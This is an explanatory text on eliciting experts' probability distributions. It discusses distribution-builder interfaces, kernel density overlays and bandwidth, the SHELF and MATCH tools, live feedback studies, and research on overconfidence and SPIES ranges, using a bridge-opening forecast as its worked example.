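A running count shows how much of the task is left. MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool*, a free website for questioning experts, displays the total number of chips placed. The 20-ball interface in *Imagining Replications*, by Hullman, Kay and colleagues, showed how many balls remained and turned any surplus balls red. A count prevents incomplete answers, but it is the same for every arrangement of the balls, so it can't alert people to a shape they didn't intend.

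An implied statement turns the answer into a sentence the person can dispute. On the five-month grid, the forecaster's 20 balls were split across the bins as 0, 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. The software could respond, "You give a 10% chance of more than 40 months." The forecaster believes the chance is 8.3% and would probably accept that statement, but would object at once to "You give no chance to months 45 to 50 and a 5% chance to months 50 to 55." Choosing the statements in advance is difficult because few people would read a long list.

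To fit a curve, the software uses one family of distributions, such as the lognormal, and draws the member closest to the balls. A lognormal always has one peak, so the curve doesn't show a gap between clusters of balls. A kernel density overlay is also smooth, but it isn't limited to one family and can have as many peaks as the balls do.

### A bump on every ball

To draw the overlay, the software centres a small bell curve on each ball and adds these bumps up. If there are N balls at positions x₁ to x_N, the height of the overlay at x is

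f(x) = 1/(N × h) × Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here K is the standard bell curve and h is the bandwidth, which is the standard deviation of each bump. Dividing by N × h makes the total area 1.

A ball in a bin has no exact position, so the software can place it at the midpoint. The bridge forecaster then has two balls at 7.5 months, four at 12.5, and so on up to the last one at 52.5. Suppose h is 4 months. At month 48, the ball at 52.5 contributes 0.212 to the sum, the one at 42.5 contributes 0.155 and the one at 37.5 contributes 0.013. The others add almost nothing. The total is 0.380, and dividing by 20 × 4 gives a height of 0.0047 per month. At month 52 the same calculation gives 0.0053, so the overlay rises again after month 48 and has a small second peak.

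| Curve | Second peak | Height of the main peak (per month) | Chance of a wait below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay, bandwidth 4 months | Small, near month 52 | 0.037 | 0.3% |
| Overlay, bandwidth 5 months | None | 0.036 | 0.8% |
| Overlay, bandwidth 5.5 months | None | 0.035 | 1.1% |
| Forecaster's belief | None | 0.045 | 0% |

The bump disappears at a bandwidth of about 4.5 months. Whether the forecaster sees it therefore depends on a setting that the designer chose, or left to a formula. A common rule of thumb is

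h = 0.9 × min(s, IQR/1.34) × N^(−1/5)

where s is the standard deviation of the balls and IQR is the distance between their quartiles. For the bridge, s is 11.8 months and IQR/1.34 is 11.2, so h is 0.9 × 11.2 × 0.549, or about 5.5 months, and the overlay has one peak.

Statisticians designed this rule for random samples from something like a bell curve. A larger sample is better evidence of fine detail, so the rule narrows the bumps as N grows. But the number of balls in a builder is a design choice, unrelated to how much the forecaster knows. If the builder had supplied 100 balls and the forecaster had put five wherever there is now one, the histogram would have the same shape, but the rule would give a bandwidth of 4.0 months and the second peak would return.

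Smoothing also fills in real gaps. The forecaster who was waiting for the council vote put 14 balls between months 10 and 20, none between 20 and 30, and six after that. The rule gives a bandwidth of 6.1 months for those balls. The overlay still has two humps, but the curve between them falls only to about two-thirds of the smaller hump's height, and 18% of the area lies between months 20 and 30. The forecaster believes the chance of an opening then is below 1%. Even a bandwidth of 4 months puts 12% there.

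Hard limits cause a similar problem. The bumps on the earliest balls extend below zero, so the 5.5-month overlay gives a 1.1% chance that the bridge opened before the forecaster answered. In all, it puts 5.2% of the probability below month 5, where the forecaster placed no balls and thinks the chance is only 0.3%. The software can fold the probability below zero back onto the positive side, or smooth the logarithms of the waits. Folding still leaves too much probability just above zero. Smoothing the logarithms suits the bridge better, but it widens the bumps at long waits, which would hide a real gap there.

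Overlays also overstate uncertainty slightly, because the variance of the overlay is the variance of the balls plus h², the variance of each bump. For the bridge, the standard deviation rises from 11.5 to 12.8 months. Researchers who show an overlay should therefore still calculate the results from the balls.

### Examples with a plausibility attached

The overlay gives every ball the same weight, which makes sense only if people put more balls where they think the value is more likely. Someone asked for examples of possible values may instead try to cover the whole range. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, proposes asking how plausible each example is and fitting a curve to those judgements. If the expert gives examples xᵢ with plausibilities zᵢ, the software chooses the parameters θ that minimise

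Q = Σ (f(xᵢ, θ) − zᵢ)²

where f is the density of the chosen family.

Suppose the bridge forecaster names waits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 months. If the software treats these as random draws, the best-fitting lognormal has a median of 26 months and gives a 40% chance of waiting more than 30, but the forecaster believes that chance is 20.9%. If the forecaster adds that, compared with a wait of 20 months, 10 is 77% as plausible, 30 is 48%, 40 is 19% and 50 is 7%, then the forecaster's own lognormal is the only one that fits all five judgements, apart from rounding. The plausibilities need only be proportional to the densities, because the software can estimate their scale along with the curve.

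Real reports would be less exact. Pitcan compares the method with fitting the examples alone, assuming that the examples are random draws from the expert's belief. The plausibilities improve the estimate as long as their typical error is below roughly 60% of the true height. That allows for large errors, and people seem to find relative heights easier to judge than areas. Spreading the examples out can also help. In simulations with 30 examples from a normal distribution, spacing them evenly within two standard deviations of the centre cut the mean squared error by 31%.

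Pitcan describes a possible tool that would update the curve after each example and show it to the expert. The evidence so far comes from theory and simulation, so it covers how well the fitting works but not how people would react to seeing the curve. The method also needs a family of curves, and a family with only one peak would hide the effect of the council vote, no matter how accurate the plausibilities were.

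### How SHELF and MATCH show a fit

The best-known expert elicitation tools, SHELF and MATCH, display distributions fitted from parametric families rather than kernel density overlays. According to Oakley in *Expert elicitation*, MATCH is a web tool built on earlier SHELF code. It lets a facilitator and an expert in different places work on the same screen.

MATCH fits each family by least squares, whether the expert places chips or answers questions. With quartiles q₁, m and q₃, it minimises

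(F(q₁) − 0.25)² + (F(m) − 0.5)² + (F(q₃) − 0.75)²

In MATCH, the user picks one of six distribution families or lets the tool select the best fit. The tool then draws the density and reports any two percentiles.

Morris and colleagues suggest using those percentiles to ask about something the expert hasn't already stated. After an expert has placed chips, for instance, the facilitator can show the tertiles and ask whether the three intervals seem equally likely. An expert who disagrees changes the original judgements, and the software refits the curve, ideally in real time. In *SHELF*, O'Hagan likes that MATCH users can watch the curve change as they alter their answers, although the tool's instructions are to open the feedback window when they have finished.

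As with the bridge quartiles, the tails depend on the distribution family. In a SHELF example, two experts agree on a median of 30% and quartiles of 25% and 40% for a candidate's share of the vote. The 5% fractile is 12.5% under a normal curve, 15.2% under a beta and 20.0% under a skew-normal. Across all the families, it ranges from 2.1% to 20.0%. According to SHELF, a log Student-t fits best but a beta would do. The log Student-t gives the candidate about an 11% chance of winning more than half the vote, and the beta gives about 6%.

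The beta also doesn't reproduce what the experts said. It gives a 28.3% chance that the share is below 25%, where they had said 25%, and a 45.6% chance that it is below 30%, where they had said 50%. SHELF's feedback lists the stated and fitted probabilities side by side, which makes the change easy to spot. Experts who saw only the smooth curve would have to notice by eye that their median had moved.

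### What happened when people saw curves

The most striking result comes from a program that showed people scores instead of probabilities. van Lenthe (1993), in *A blueprint of ELI*, thought that many people misread density curves, so the program drew the score they would earn for every possible true value. For a percentage rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score at a true value t was

S = 10 × max(ln f(t), −8)

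where f is the beta density behind the curve. A completely flat density scores 0 everywhere. Suppose someone thinks a share is most likely 60% and chooses a beta curve with parameters 16 and 11. They would earn about 13 points if the truth were 55%, nothing if it were 43%, and lose 32 points if it were 85%.

The left and right arrow keys moved the best guess one percentage point at a time, and the up and down keys made the curve steeper or flatter. A steeper curve meant a higher maximum score but a loss over more of the range, so before committing to an answer, people could see what they risked by being too sure.

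Van Lenthe compared the ELI program with a standard method and with typing in a best guess and two bounds. Answers from the other two methods were strongly overconfident, while ELI almost eliminated the bias. ELI was also the only method whose users scored better on average than someone who always gave a flat distribution. But it differed from the others in several ways, including the controls and the curves available, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the live display contributed.

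Another of van Lenthe's experiments, with 304 people, comes closer to isolating the effect of live feedback. People used versions of ELI that drew the score curve from different formulas. Their answers were similarly accurate with three formulas that reward honesty, and significantly worse with a linear formula that doesn't. This is good evidence that people respond to what a live curve shows them, and it means a badly designed curve can make answers worse.

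Hullman and colleagues tested a different kind of feedback, in which people sketched a prediction and then saw the correct distribution. They told 362 online workers about an experiment in which 40 rats received a stimulant, and asked what results would appear if scientists repeated it many times. Some workers sketched their prediction before seeing the answer, some worked through a lesson on the relevant formula, and the rest retyped the study's figures. Everyone then read about a new experiment on the productivity of eight software engineers and drew the results they expected from repeating it.

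People who had sketched a prediction for the rats did better with the engineers. Their Kullback-Leibler divergence was about a quarter lower, although the effect varied a lot between people and the plausible reduction ranged from a few percent to almost half. The lesson didn't help, and sketching didn't clearly improve people's memory of the rat results. Since everyone saw the correct distribution for the rats, the gain came from committing to a prediction before seeing it. The bridge forecaster can't have this kind of feedback, because nobody knows the right answer yet, but it would suit a practice round on bridges that have already opened.

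Before that experiment, Hullman and colleagues had 80 people copy a bell curve with a selection of twelve interfaces. People rated the interfaces that drew a smooth curve about 20 points higher on a 100-point satisfaction scale than those that used balls. They may also have been faster and more accurate with curves, but chance could explain those differences. The target was a smooth bell, which favored interfaces that round off every corner. Those interfaces would not have had this advantage with the council-vote belief.

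### Live updates with nine users

*Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment* reports a small usability study that comes closest to testing live feedback on chips. One version of the software showed a fitted curve after users had placed 20 chips. The other updated the curve with each chip and let users stop after seven. Of the nine participants, seven tried both versions, and five of those seven preferred the live one.

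The live version also required less work, so participants may have preferred it because they could place fewer chips. Stopping early makes the distribution coarser, because each of seven chips is worth 14% of the probability. The study did not measure whether either version produced more accurate answers.

All nine users said that the curves represented their beliefs accurately, but three of them had not understood what the chips meant in at least one of the versions they used. The curve may have helped these three by showing in a familiar form what they had not grasped from the chips, and they did say that they understood it in the end. Or they might have accepted any reasonable-looking curve. Their approval is equally consistent with both explanations.

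Reviews disagree about how well the benefit of live feedback is established. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, write that the instant visual feedback in SHELF and MATCH has been found beneficial. The five-step proposal favours feedback but treats the improvement as an assumption, citing two systematic reviews that found the accuracy and reliability of elicitation methods inadequately tested. That caution seems right for overlay curves, because none of these studies randomly gave some people a distribution builder with an overlay and others the same builder without one. It is reasonable to hope that an overlay helps, but these studies have not measured its benefit.

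There is better evidence for showing people what their answers imply. Leemann and colleagues showed people the four intervals implied by their quartiles and asked whether these seemed equally likely. For one set of election results, this group's divergence was 0.13, compared with 0.98 for a group that wasn't asked. The comparison was randomised and had a known answer, but participants typed quartiles rather than placing balls.

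### Correcting a mistake or approving a picture

The main argument for live feedback is that, while the balls are still on the screen, forecasters can say whether they meant to leave a gap and can fix it in a few seconds if they didn't. A researcher who finds the gap a week later has to guess, as the Dutch team did when it repaired the deans' stickers.

An overlay has to be rough enough to show a false gap in the balls. With a bandwidth of 5.5 months, the curve looks much like the forecaster's belief, so the forecaster approves it and leaves the gap in place. With a bandwidth of 4 months, the bump near month 52 is visible, but the quickest way to remove it is to move the last ball down one bin, which smooths the curve and cuts the tail short.

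*Towards Visualization-Supported Uncertainty Elicitation*, a 2025 paper by Piccolotto, Öztank and colleagues that sets out research questions for such interfaces, describes the wider risk. A person adjusts the input until the displayed curve matches what they believe. This works only if the belief is clear enough to compare with a curve. If it isn't, the person may stop when the curve looks "good enough", and the software will record that curve as their belief.

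People would also struggle to notice a curve of the wrong width. In a later step of the five-step method, the expert gives an estimate and a lower and upper bound, and the software fits a curve to 100 copies of the estimate and 10 copies of each bound. An estimate of 20 months with bounds of 10 and 30 produces a standard deviation of about 4.1 months. If the designers had chosen 20 copies of each bound, the standard deviation would have been about 5.3 months. That difference is about as large as the typical error when Newburger and colleagues had people fit bell curves by eye, so many experts would probably have approved either curve.

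An expert's approval of a curve doesn't guarantee its accuracy either. Four regional directors of a financial institution used the full method to predict average turnover per professional, and could adjust their curves until they were satisfied. The actual figure, on the study's rescaled measure, was 2.29. One director's curve was centred close to this, at 2.35. Another's was centred at 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the actual figure was almost three standard deviations above the centre.

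A curve that appears early may also become an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little. Falconer and colleagues warn that a number mentioned by a facilitator can have this effect, and a curve drawn after the first few balls could too. Showing the curve only after the person has placed every ball would avoid this and still leave time for corrections. It would also prevent people from arranging the last few balls to make the curve look better.

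Piccolotto and colleagues suggest that software could take over some of a facilitator's work, such as pointing out extreme or inconsistent judgements, and that the effort should depend on how serious a mistake would be. For the bridge, the costly mistake would be to misjudge the chance of the $10 million penalty for opening after month 60. That chance is zero in the 20-ball distribution and 0.4% in the 5.5-month overlay, where the tail is too thin to see on most screens. A forecaster who had approved the curve could still object to the sentence "You give no chance to a wait of more than 60 months."

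## Does giving a whole distribution reduce overconfidence?

Live feedback can show people what their answer implies, but not whether they are too sure of it, as most people are. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that, in typical studies, ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time contain it only 30% to 60% of the time. Moore and Healy call this overprecision in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. It can be expensive, as it was for an American manufacturer that McKenzie and colleagues describe. The company planned a factory around its marketing staff's range of likely sales, but the range was too narrow and the factory couldn't meet demand.

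Knowing the subject does little to reduce overconfidence. McKenzie and colleagues asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students in San Diego about both the technology industry and the students' university, so each group was expert on half the questions. When the answers were percentages, the experts' 90% ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%. The experts' ranges were closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two differences almost cancelled out. Other students, asked to predict these results, expected the experts' ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time.

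### Naming a range and judging one

People often give inconsistent answers when they name a 90% range, as in a fractile question, and when they judge the probability of a given range, as in a fixed-value question. Suppose the bridge forecaster names 12 to 33 months as a 90% range. Under the forecaster's lognormal belief, that range has only a 69% chance of containing the true value, and the forecaster might give that figure if asked directly.

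Teigen and Jørgensen found this kind of inconsistency in 2005, according to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*. People gave 90% ranges for quantities such as the population of Spain, then estimated the chance that their ranges contained the truth at only around 50%. They seem to have known that they were unsure, but not how wide a 90% range had to be.

Winman, Hansson and Juslin used this difference to design a method in 2004. A person judges the probability that a value falls within a proposed range, and the procedure narrows or widens the range until the judged probability reaches the target. People were less overconfident with these ranges than with ranges they named themselves, but the improvement disappeared when they went back to naming ranges.

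Experts can also name a range first and then say how confident they are in it. *How To Survey Confidence*, a blog post, quotes a study that used this procedure and found that 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. That was an improvement on earlier studies, but the experts were still overconfident.

### How SPIES turns bins into a range

Filling in a histogram is also a way of judging ranges, because each bin is a range that the researcher has chosen. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, used this to create Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES. It works like this:

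1. The researcher divides all the possible values into bins.
2. The person gives each bin a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 100%.
3. The software starts with the most probable bin and adds neighbouring bins for as long as the total stays at or below 90%.
4. If the total is still below 90%, the software adds just enough of the more probable neighbouring bin to reach it.

The bridge forecaster used 20 balls to assign probabilities of 10%, 40%, 30%, 15% and 5% to the first five ten-month bins. The software would calculate the 90% range from these probabilities, so the forecaster never has to decide how wide it should be. It would start with months 10 to 20 and add the next two bins, for a total of 85%. It would then take the remaining 5% from the upper half of the first bin, giving a range of 5 to 40 months.

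Haran and colleagues compared these ranges with 90% ranges that people named directly.

| What people estimated | Hit rate with SPIES | Hit rate with named ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh's high temperature a month ahead | 88% | 74% |
| Washington's high temperature a month ahead | 74% | 29% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 77% | 54% |

In the Pittsburgh experiment, 103 people used both methods and also gave separate 5% and 95% fractiles. The fractile ranges contained the truth 74% of the time, the same as the named ranges.

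The weather results may make SPIES look better than it is. Washington's actual temperatures were between 31 and 40°F, and the middle of every scale the researchers used was about 35°F, so anyone drawn to the middle would have moved towards the right answer.

The questions about presidents are a better test, because the elections were spread across the twentieth century and the researchers told everyone the limits of the scale. Across 334 people, SPIES still did much better, although its ranges contained the correct year 77% of the time instead of the intended 90%. It did better because its ranges were wider, averaging 36 years compared with 18 for named ranges, while the midpoints were about equally accurate.

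Haran and colleagues also reported that using SPIES led people to give wider ranges on later questions. Those ranges averaged 20.8 years, compared with 15.6 for people who hadn't used SPIES yet. The researchers concluded that filling in the bins had taught people to consider more possibilities.

### Ten studies that measured confidence the same way

Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, saw two problems with this evidence. The earlier research had calculated one set of ranges from bins and asked people for the other directly, so it measured confidence differently under each method. People might also feel obliged to put some probability in bins they thought impossible, which would widen the calculated range without making anyone less confident.

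To avoid both problems, Hu and Simmons had everyone make a prediction and then answer the same questions about how confident they were in it. People rated their confidence from 1 to 9 and gave the percentage chance that they were right, with "right" usually meaning within 3 or 5 points of the truth. In one study they could also bet a 20-cent bonus on their prediction. The groups differed only in whether people also built a distribution, named a 90% range or did neither.

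Participants made predictions about American football and basketball games, or about other people's preferences, such as the percentage of respondents who would choose Thanksgiving over Christmas. Nobody could look up the answers. Building a distribution usually increased confidence, although Hu and Simmons had expected it to do the opposite. The table compares people who built a distribution with people who gave only a prediction, in the nine studies that had both groups.

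| Study and subject | Stated chance of being right, prediction only | Stated chance, with distribution | Actually right, prediction only | Actually right, with distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, football | 59% | 63% | 39% | 36% |
| 3, preferences | 47% | 52% | 23% | 23% |
| 4, preferences | 54% | 53% | 16% | 17% |
| 5, preferences | 62% | 66% | 43% | 44% |
| 6, football | 49% | 51% | 25% | 27% |
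| 7, preferences | 47% | 50% | 26% | 26% |
| 8, preferences | 50% | 52% | 17% | 19% |
| 9, basketball | 57% | 62% | 33% | 35% |
| 10, basketball | 56% | 61% | 42% | 42% |

Confidence ratings were significantly higher with a distribution in seven of these studies, and the stated chances were significantly higher in five. Study 4 found no effect. In the betting study, people who built a distribution were slightly more willing to bet, but the difference was not statistically significant. Study 1 had no prediction-only group, and its participants were about equally confident whether they built a distribution or named a range.

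Building a distribution typically added 2 to 5 points to people's stated chance of being right. This increase is small compared with the overconfidence of people who gave only a prediction, who overstated their chance of being right by 14 to 38 points.

Hu and Simmons then tested which part of the task raised confidence. In three studies, some people only ticked the bins that might contain the answer. This lowered their confidence ratings slightly in one study and had no clear effect in the other two. People who ticked bins and then gave them probabilities became more confident, so assigning the probabilities seems to raise confidence. In the basketball studies, people put more than 80% of their probability, on average, in the three bins around their own guess. Seeing a large pile there may have convinced them that they were right.

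The supplement to the paper gives some reasons for caution. The effect usually shrank as people made more predictions. In Study 3, the difference in confidence ratings fell from 0.32 standard deviations on the first question to 0.09 on the fourth. Hu and Simmons also ran a study in which building a distribution slightly lowered confidence ratings, but they left it out of the main paper because participants had found the questions confusing. In two further studies, people rated their confidence before and after building a distribution. Most didn't change their rating, and about as many became less confident as became more confident.

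The ten studies are strong evidence that building a distribution doesn't make people much less confident, but weaker evidence that it will make people more confident in other settings, especially since none of them tested experts.

### How far the findings conflict

Hu and Simmons mostly reproduced the finding that ranges calculated from distributions are wider than ranges people name. In Study 1, the calculated ranges were about 39 points wide on average, compared with 19 for the named ranges. In Study 3, the averages were 41 and 37 points, respectively. The calculated ranges were narrower than the named ones in Study 6, probably because the calculation cut them off at 0 and 40 points.

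A person can be confident in a best guess and still give a wide range, because a 90% range depends mainly on the tails of a distribution, while confidence in the guess depends on its middle. For example, one person forecasting when a bridge will open might see a 60% chance that it opens within 5 months of their best guess and have a 90% range 40 months wide. Another might see only a 50% chance of being that close and have a 90% range 25 months wide. The first is more confident in their best guess, but less confident as measured by the width of the range. A poster by Li (2024) also reports that different measures of precision agree less than they should.

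In Study 3, people were less overconfident in their histograms than when asked directly how confident they were. Among those who made their prediction first, the bin containing the prediction received 35% of the probability on average. The same people then put the chance of being within 5 percentage points, a window about as wide as one bin, at 51%, but only 23% of their predictions were that close. The comparison is rough because the bin wasn't centred on the prediction, but it suggests that researchers should take probabilities from the histogram instead of asking people afterwards how confident they are.

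The two research teams disagree about whether SPIES widens later answers. Hu and Simmons asked 1,915 people for 90% ranges, half of them after building a distribution for the same question. The ranges averaged 29.3 percentage points wide with the distribution and 29.5 without it. Ranges calculated from the distributions averaged 39.7 points, so people named much narrower ranges than their own distributions implied.

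In the presidents experiment, people who named ranges after using SPIES were further into the quiz, and they may have become less sure of their knowledge by then. Haran and colleagues found no sign of ranges widening within each half of the quiz, but Hu and Simmons consider that check inconclusive. The newer test is larger and avoids the problem. However, its participants built one distribution before each named range, while those in the presidents experiment answered eight questions with SPIES first, so more practice might still have an effect.

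### Why the histograms are still too narrow

People can be less overconfident when they fill in a histogram than when they name a range, and still make the histogram too narrow. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, asked 594 people to fill bins for quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in a particular city. On average, they gave their favoured bins probabilities that were about 10 percentage points too high.

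Another of their experiments, with 960 people, helps explain why. One group estimated what share of cases fell in the most common category, without having to name it. They said 42% on average, and the correct figure was 41%. The other group chose the category they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a random case would fall in it. They said 41%, but only 28% of cases fell in the categories they chose.

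People therefore had a good idea of how concentrated the real distribution was, but didn't allow for the chance that they had picked the wrong category. The bridge forecaster could make the same mistake after studying delays on past bridges. Even an accurate record of those delays would give too narrow a distribution if the past bridges might not be comparable.

### Why a wider range isn't always better

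Bins can widen a range without changing the forecaster's beliefs. Suppose another forecaster is certain that the bridge will open between months 10 and 30. With the same seven bins, this forecaster puts 11 balls in the bin for months 10 to 20 and 9 in the next. SPIES would calculate a 90% range of 10 to 28 months. If the forecaster doesn't like leaving bins empty and moves one ball into each of the five empty bins, the range becomes 0 to 50 months. The wider range is more likely to contain the opening date, but the forecaster is just as certain as before.

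Something like this may have happened in the basketball studies. Some people first ticked the bins that might contain the answer. Hu and Simmons found that 62% of them in one study and 65% in the other later gave some probability to a bin they hadn't ticked. They may have felt obliged to use more bins, or they may have ticked only the bins they thought worth considering.

However, people don't use every bin they are shown. In the Washington experiment, Haran and colleagues doubled the span of the scale but kept the bins 10°F wide. People still used about five bins, and their ranges stayed about 33°F wide. Wider bins did produce wider ranges, much as partition dependence would predict.

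Width also has a cost. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $500,000. Estimates of $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000 are both correct, but only the first is much use to someone deciding what to bid. A fair score should therefore reward ranges that contain the truth and penalise unnecessary width. Adding the pinball losses for the 5% and 95% fractiles and multiplying by 20 gives one:

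score = width of the range + 20 × distance from the range to the truth

The distance is zero if the range contains the truth, and lower scores are better. If the bridge opens in month 38, a range of 12 to 33 months misses by 5 months and scores 121, which is 21 for its width plus 100 for the miss. A range of 0 to 80 months scores 80. The forecaster's own 5% and 95% fractiles, 8.8 and 45.5 months, score 36.7.

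The next table shows the average score each range would earn if the forecaster's lognormal belief were correct.

| Range (months) | Width | Chance of containing the opening date | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 33 | 21 | 69% | 63.9 |
| 5 to 40, from the 20 balls | 35 | 91% | 53.9 |
| 8.8 to 45.5 | 36.7 | 90% | 49.9 |
| 0 to 80 | 80 | 99.7% | 80.8 |

The honest fractiles have the best average score. The range from the balls is slightly narrower and contains the opening date slightly more often, but it scores worse because it misses by more when delays are long.

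The same score can help judge whether the extra width was worthwhile in the presidents experiment, where SPIES ranges were 18 years wider than named ranges but missed 23% of the time instead of 46%. If the misses were equally large under both methods, SPIES gets the better (lower) score when the average miss is more than about 4 years. With an average miss of 6 years, the scores would be about 64 for SPIES and 73 for named ranges. Someone who knew nothing and gave every decade the same probability would get a 90-year range and a score of at least 90.
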